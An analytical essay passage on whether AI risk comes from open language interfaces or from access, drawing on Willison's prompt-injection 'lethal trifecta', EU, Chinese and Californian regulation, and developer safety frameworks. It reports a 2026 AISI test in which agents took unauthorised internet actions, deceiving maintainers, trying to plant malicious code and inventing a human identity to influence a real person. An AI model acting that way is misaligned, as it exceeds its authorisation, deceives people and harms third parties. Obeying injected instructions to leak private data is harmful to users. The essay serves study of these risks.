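In a longer 2025 essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They describe it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They say AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and not on intelligence. By that definition, Knight Capital's unintelligent router had far more power than a brilliant model on a sealed computer. If they are right, limiting what a system can reach is the natural way to control it, whatever its interface.

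*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects that intelligence has always tended to bring power. The most powerful people are not usually the cleverest, but they can hire the cleverest. A computer could likewise hire people and other AI systems. The response also criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for comparing AI with people who use AI, because any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people.

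The point about hiring is a problem for the reply, which treats capability and access as separate. A capable system may be able to get access that its operator never gave it. An agent that can write to strangers could ask one of them to open an account, and an agent that is good at finding software flaws could use one to enter another computer. An operator who wants to limit access therefore has to consider what the system could obtain as well as what it starts with.

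### Three ingredients for stealing data

Simon Willison, whose earlier idea the CaMeL system uses, warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining three things in one AI agent: access to private data, exposure to text or images that an attacker could control, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection can make it send the private data to an attacker.

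The same language model could run all of these assistants:

| Assistant | Private data | Strangers' text | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the user's own diary and answers on the screen | Yes | No | No |
| Reads public web pages and posts summaries online | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reads and answers the user's email | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the email assistant has all three. A hidden instruction could make the web assistant post something embarrassing, but it has no private data to leak. The diary assistant has plenty of private data, but is out of strangers' reach. The model and its language interface are the same in every row, so the differences in risk come from what the operator has connected to the model.

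An operator can use this rule without knowing how often the model falls for an attack. If the email assistant could only draft replies, an injected instruction would have to get past the user, who can read each draft before sending it. That protection weakens if the user stops reading the drafts.

Willison's rule is about data theft, so an assistant that breaks the combination can still be dangerous. An agent that can delete files can cause damage without sending anything out. An attacker who targets an agent that can make payments may not care about private data.

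One ingredient of Willison's combination, exposure to strangers' text, is also about the interface. An old-fashioned spam filter reads emails from strangers and has access to a private mailbox, but a sender can't tell it to do something new. A language model can take the same emails as requests for almost anything. The combination is therefore good evidence that access affects how much damage an attacker can do, but it doesn't show that the interface is irrelevant.

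### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

An accident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 illustrates both points. AISI was testing language models as agents on cybersecurity challenges. Information Security Buzz reports that AISI had given the agents access to the public internet and switched off some safeguards to see how they would behave with fewer restrictions.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute contained the activity within about an hour, investigated, and found that agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In some of these, the agents tried to deceive software maintainers or put malicious code into an open-source project. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which states that the attempts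 failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

Internet access was clearly necessary here, because an agent without it can't contact the maintainers of a software project unless it first escapes its test environment. The 10 runs out of 122 are not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither of the models responsible is commercially available in the configuration AISI tested.

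But access doesn't explain everything, because the models behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to AlgeriaTech, AISI ran Mythos 5 43 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 35 times, both with internet access and with their cyber safeguards off. The five other models that AISI tested took no unauthorised actions in the remaining 44 runs. These numbers are small, and several actions could come from the same run, but the differences suggest that the choice of model mattered a lot. All the runs that went wrong had internet access on and safeguards off, so we can't tell from them how much each setting contributed.

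AlgeriaTech also reports that one agent, which AISI had given an internet connection, invented a human identity without anyone telling it to and used it to try to influence a real person. It did so by writing convincing messages, which a chess program with the same connection could not have done.

### Where access ends and the interface begins

People who think high-bandwidth interfaces are special can answer that an open interface tends to lead to more access. Open language lets one system serve almost any purpose and take instructions from anyone. Operators then have a reason to connect it to email, files, payments and other programs, because it can use all of them. If this is right, someone who blames the access for the risk may be overlooking what led to that access.

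The definitions of interface and access overlap, which makes the question harder to settle. An email tool is part of the interface because it is a channel for output, and part of the system's access because the system can act through it. An agent that has the tool therefore differs from one that doesn't in both interface and access.

Three systems help separate them: a chat model without tools, an agent with tools running on the same model, and a narrow design tool like the molecule generator.

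| | Chat model without tools | Agent with tools | Molecule generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people can use it for** | Almost anything that text can do | The same, plus actions | Proposing molecules |
| **Who can redirect it** | Users and the authors of documents it reads | The same, plus the authors of anything its tools fetch | People who can change its scoring |
| **What it takes to do harm** | A person who acts on the text | Often nothing more | A person with a laboratory and the skill to use it |
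| **Most reliable limit** | Control over who may use it | Limits on the tools | Control over the software and materials |

A chat model and an agent converse in the same way, but the agent can do harm without waiting for a person to act. This is the best comparison for the view that no kind of interface is specially dangerous, although the tools belong to both categories.

The chat model and the molecule generator have different interfaces, and neither can act alone. It is hard to say which is more dangerous without knowing who is using it. A skilled chemist with bad intentions might get more from the generator, while a fraudster or a beginner in biology would get more from the chat model. This also supports the reply, which counts the user as one factor in risk.

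Suppose a company connects the molecule generator to the chat model, so that people can ask for molecules in plain English. The generator still proposes the same molecules, and nobody gains access to a laboratory. But many more people can operate it, and someone who wants a different kind of molecule may only need to write a sentence, whereas Urbina and Ekins had to edit a program. Sandbrink expected language models to widen access to design tools in this way. This change is consistent with the reply, since it concerns who uses the system, but the interface brought those users in.

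Adding a language interface can also make the generator safer. The generator optimised for toxicity as readily as for medicine because it had no information about what the molecules were for. Developers can train a language model to refuse requests that sound like a plan to poison someone. But users can lie about their purpose, and anyone with a copy of the generator can bypass the language model.

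The wide range of uses also creates a risk that doesn't depend on any one user. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures could become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same models. Knight Capital's error began in one firm's router, whereas a flaw in a popular language model could appear on the same day in a hospital's records, a bank's correspondence and a newspaper's research. This isn't unique to language, since operating systems have a similar weakness, but a program that only proposes molecules will not be running in all those places.

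One can change only the interface even for an agent with tools. Suppose a delivery company has an agent that emails its customers. In one version, the agent can write any text. In the other, it chooses one of eight messages written by staff, such as "Your parcel will arrive tomorrow." Both versions use the same model, email account and list of customers. The free-text version could invent a debt and demand payment, or pretend to be a customer's bank. The restricted version could at worst send the wrong message, or send it too often, which a simple check like the one Knight Capital lacked would catch.

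So the interface can change the risk even when the model, tools and people stay the same. Someone defending the reply could call the eight messages a limit on access, but the company would have the same reason to use them.

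## Do laws and developers' safety rules treat the interface as a category of risk?

A lawmaker could turn the delivery company's choice into a rule that sets stricter duties for an agent that writes free text than for one that picks from eight messages. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026, has no such rule. Most of its duties depend on what people use a system for or how capable a model is, but one depends on whether a system interacts with people.

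### Use, contact and capability in the EU AI Act

The Act places its longest list of duties on "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two groups of these systems. The first is systems for fields that Annex III of the Act lists, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second is AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

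Suppose a company uses AI to decide which job applicants to interview. The Act treats the system as high-risk whether it scores each applicant from 1 to 10 or discusses them at length with a manager. A chatbot that the manager uses to plan the office party isn't high-risk. This part of the Act fits the view that use matters more than the interface.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The start date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028.

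Article 50 comes closer to a rule about interfaces. It covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" (ai-act-law.eu, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). Developers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Omnibus didn't delay this duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

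In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, approved its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* points out that the guidelines go beyond the AI Act's wording by including AI agents that are merely capable of interacting with a person while doing their work, such as negotiating a contract or arranging an appointment.

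Direct contact with people isn't the same as a high-bandwidth interface, though. As worded, Article 50 could cover a chess program that plays strangers online, since they might take it for a human opponent, but it wouldn't cover a language model that reads contracts and never communicates with anyone. The duty protects people from mistaking what they are dealing with, which can happen even when the system can only send chess moves.

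Another part of Article 50 depends on the kind of output. Developers of systems that generate synthetic sound, images, video or text must mark that output as artificial. Developers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those classed as having "systemic risk". Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15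 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. The interface a developer later gives the model does not change this calculation.

The Commission can also put a model in this class by its own decision, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII. In the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, these criteria include the model's size, its training data and its input and output modalities, such as text to text or text to image. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

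Under the annex, the interface is therefore only one item in an overall assessment of capability and impact. The annex also doesn't single out open interfaces as the dangerous kind. Its entry on modalities gives biological sequences as an example of a type of input or output to consider, and many narrow design tools work with such sequences.

### Is "limited risk" too low for a chatbot?

People often call a system "limited-risk" if its only special duty comes from Article 50. Stefano Valente, a doctor, objects to this label for chatbots in *From Matrix to Reality*, a post on a discussion site run by the Commission. He argues that the label reflects how developers deploy a system and overlooks what hours of conversation can do to a vulnerable person.

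Valente cites a preprint that modelled 1,600 conversations between chatbots and simulated users whose mental state put them at risk of psychosis. After 60 to 180 minutes, the simulated users' distorted thinking had increased by 1.8 standard deviations, and their dependency was 2.3 standard deviations higher than in a comparison condition. These effects are large, but they are poor evidence of what happens to people, because a simulated user deteriorates if its designers have built it to respond that way.

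His objection doesn't depend on them. A notice that a chatbot is artificial does little for someone who already knows this and has grown attached anyway, as some of ELIZA's users did in the 1960s.

One reply is that Article 50 adds a duty without determining how the Act classifies the whole system. A chatbot that screens job applicants, for example, is also high-risk. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, and the model behind a popular chatbot may belong to the systemic-risk class. Valente himself thinks the Act needs no revision, only enforcement that takes into account how people actually use these systems.

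This answers the complaint about the label but leaves a gap. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot every night and gradually stops seeing his friends. If the developer hasn't used a banned technique and the chatbot has no high-risk use, Article 50 requires the developer to do little more than tell him he is talking to an AI.

### Companion chatbots in China and California

China and California have both passed rules aimed at this kind of relationship. China's internet regulator and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like interaction services. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the measures in full, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. California's law is SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025). New York regulated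 companion chatbots earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

| | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| **In effect from** | 15 July 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| **Covers** | Public services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating, and offer continuing emotional interaction | AI with a natural language interface that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs |
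| **Leaves out** | Customer service, question answering, work, study and research tools, if they involve no continuing emotional interaction | Bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, some game characters, some voice assistants |
| **Telling users it is AI** | Always | If a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors |
| **Reminders during long use** | Every two hours, for everyone | At least every three hours, for known minors |
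| **Other rules for minors** | No virtual partners or relatives, and parental consent for other companion services under 14 | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions |
| **Risk of suicide** | Provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Operator must publish a protocol and refer users to crisis services |
| **Enforcement** | Suspension of the service and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

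The Chinese rules are meant to curb emotional dependency on companion bots, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026). The Measures prohibit providers from flattering users so much that the users become dependent, and from designing a service to replace people's social contact. Providers must also stop the conversation promptly when a user asks to leave. They must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

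California's lawmakers gave a similar reason but imposed narrower duties. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), refers to "emotional manipulation risks", especially in replies about suicide and self-harm. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, cites Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after forming a romantic relationship with a chatbot. An earlier draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243*, would have required operators to take steps to prevent chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more, but the final law does not.

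Xin (2026) compares a Chinese draft with the American laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and attributes the difference to assumptions about users. In her account, American lawmakers let adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's regulators assume that users of any age may be vulnerable.

Neither set of rules covers every open interface. In California, a companion chatbot must have a natural language interface, but having one isn't enough. A company could put the same model behind the same text box in two products, and only the one that offers companionship would be a companion chatbot. The exemption for video games better supports the claim that openness matters, because lawmakers accepted a narrower range of conversation as a reason for lighter rules. A game character is exempt only if it keeps to the game and can't discuss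 mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.

Companies have already had to decide which of their products count as companions. Doubao and Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that both removed user-created characters, some of them modelled on dead relatives, but left their general assistants unchanged. Users can still tell those assistants their troubles every evening. The article points out that a writing assistant can become a confidant, and that the Measures offer no clear way to classify such a product.

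As worded, California's definition may include more of these assistants, because it depends on whether a system is *capable* of meeting social needs and exempts business tools only if people use them solely for business. Dong and Wang (2026), writing about China, criticise the use of a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and want regulators to consider users' mental condition too. That would tie protection more closely to the person than to the type of product.

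### Capability thresholds and one model with two sets of safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the companies' own rules for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers what a model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. It rates a capability "High" if it could strengthen existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

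OpenAI uses something like the test of whether a new route to harm appears, but applies it to capability. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help people with only basic training create a known threat. The definition doesn't require a conversation, although beginners would probably get such help by asking questions. Anthropic's policy also sets thresholds by capability, including helping with chemical or biological weapons and automating AI research.

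The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, which was more closely tied to conversation than the other capabilities it covered. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 and now addresses it through other rules, such as its limits on political campaigning. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot could make many people dependent on it without causing harm on that scale.

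Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but the thresholds don't determine who should be able to use it. Anthropic released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions, for users it has approved. An approved security engineer who wants to test a flaw in her company's server might therefore get an answer from Mythos that Fable would refuse to give anyone. Both versions have the same underlying capability and the same text box, so which safeguards apply depends on who the user is.

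People who deny that interfaces pose a special danger would recommend something close to this. It works best if the user is steering the model. But a hidden instruction in a document can also reach an approved user's agent, which has fewer restrictions. Approval also offers little protection against what an agent does on its own. AISI was a trusted tester, and the earlier Mythos 5 still took 17 unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

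### What a legal category is good for

The kind of hazard is only one of several factors lawmakers consider when choosing categories, and another is who needs protection. The Chinese rules allow virtual partners for adults but not for a 15-year-old, though the software could be identical.

Regulators also prefer things an inspector can check. An inspector can easily see whether an app shows a reminder after two hours, but measuring whether its users have become dependent is much harder. Just Security notes that even China's safety assessment has no separate score for emotional dependence. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is similarly practical, even if models don't become dangerous at exactly that point, because a developer can estimate the number before anyone has tested the model.

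These laws don't settle whether an interface changes the kind of risk an AI system poses. California's law refers to a natural language interface, but that doesn't establish that conversation creates a new kind of hazard, even though conversation can persuade people and harm some of them. Nor does the EU's focus on how a system is used show that the interface is irrelevant, and access clearly affects how much damage a system can do.

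The rules on conversation in Article 50, the Chinese Measures and SB 243 protect the person talking to the system, but they have no specific provision against an outsider who steers it through a document it reads. The EU requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour. But an assistant that reads and answers someone's private email isn't high-risk unless it has one of the listed uses, even if it has all three of the features that Willison says make data theft possible.
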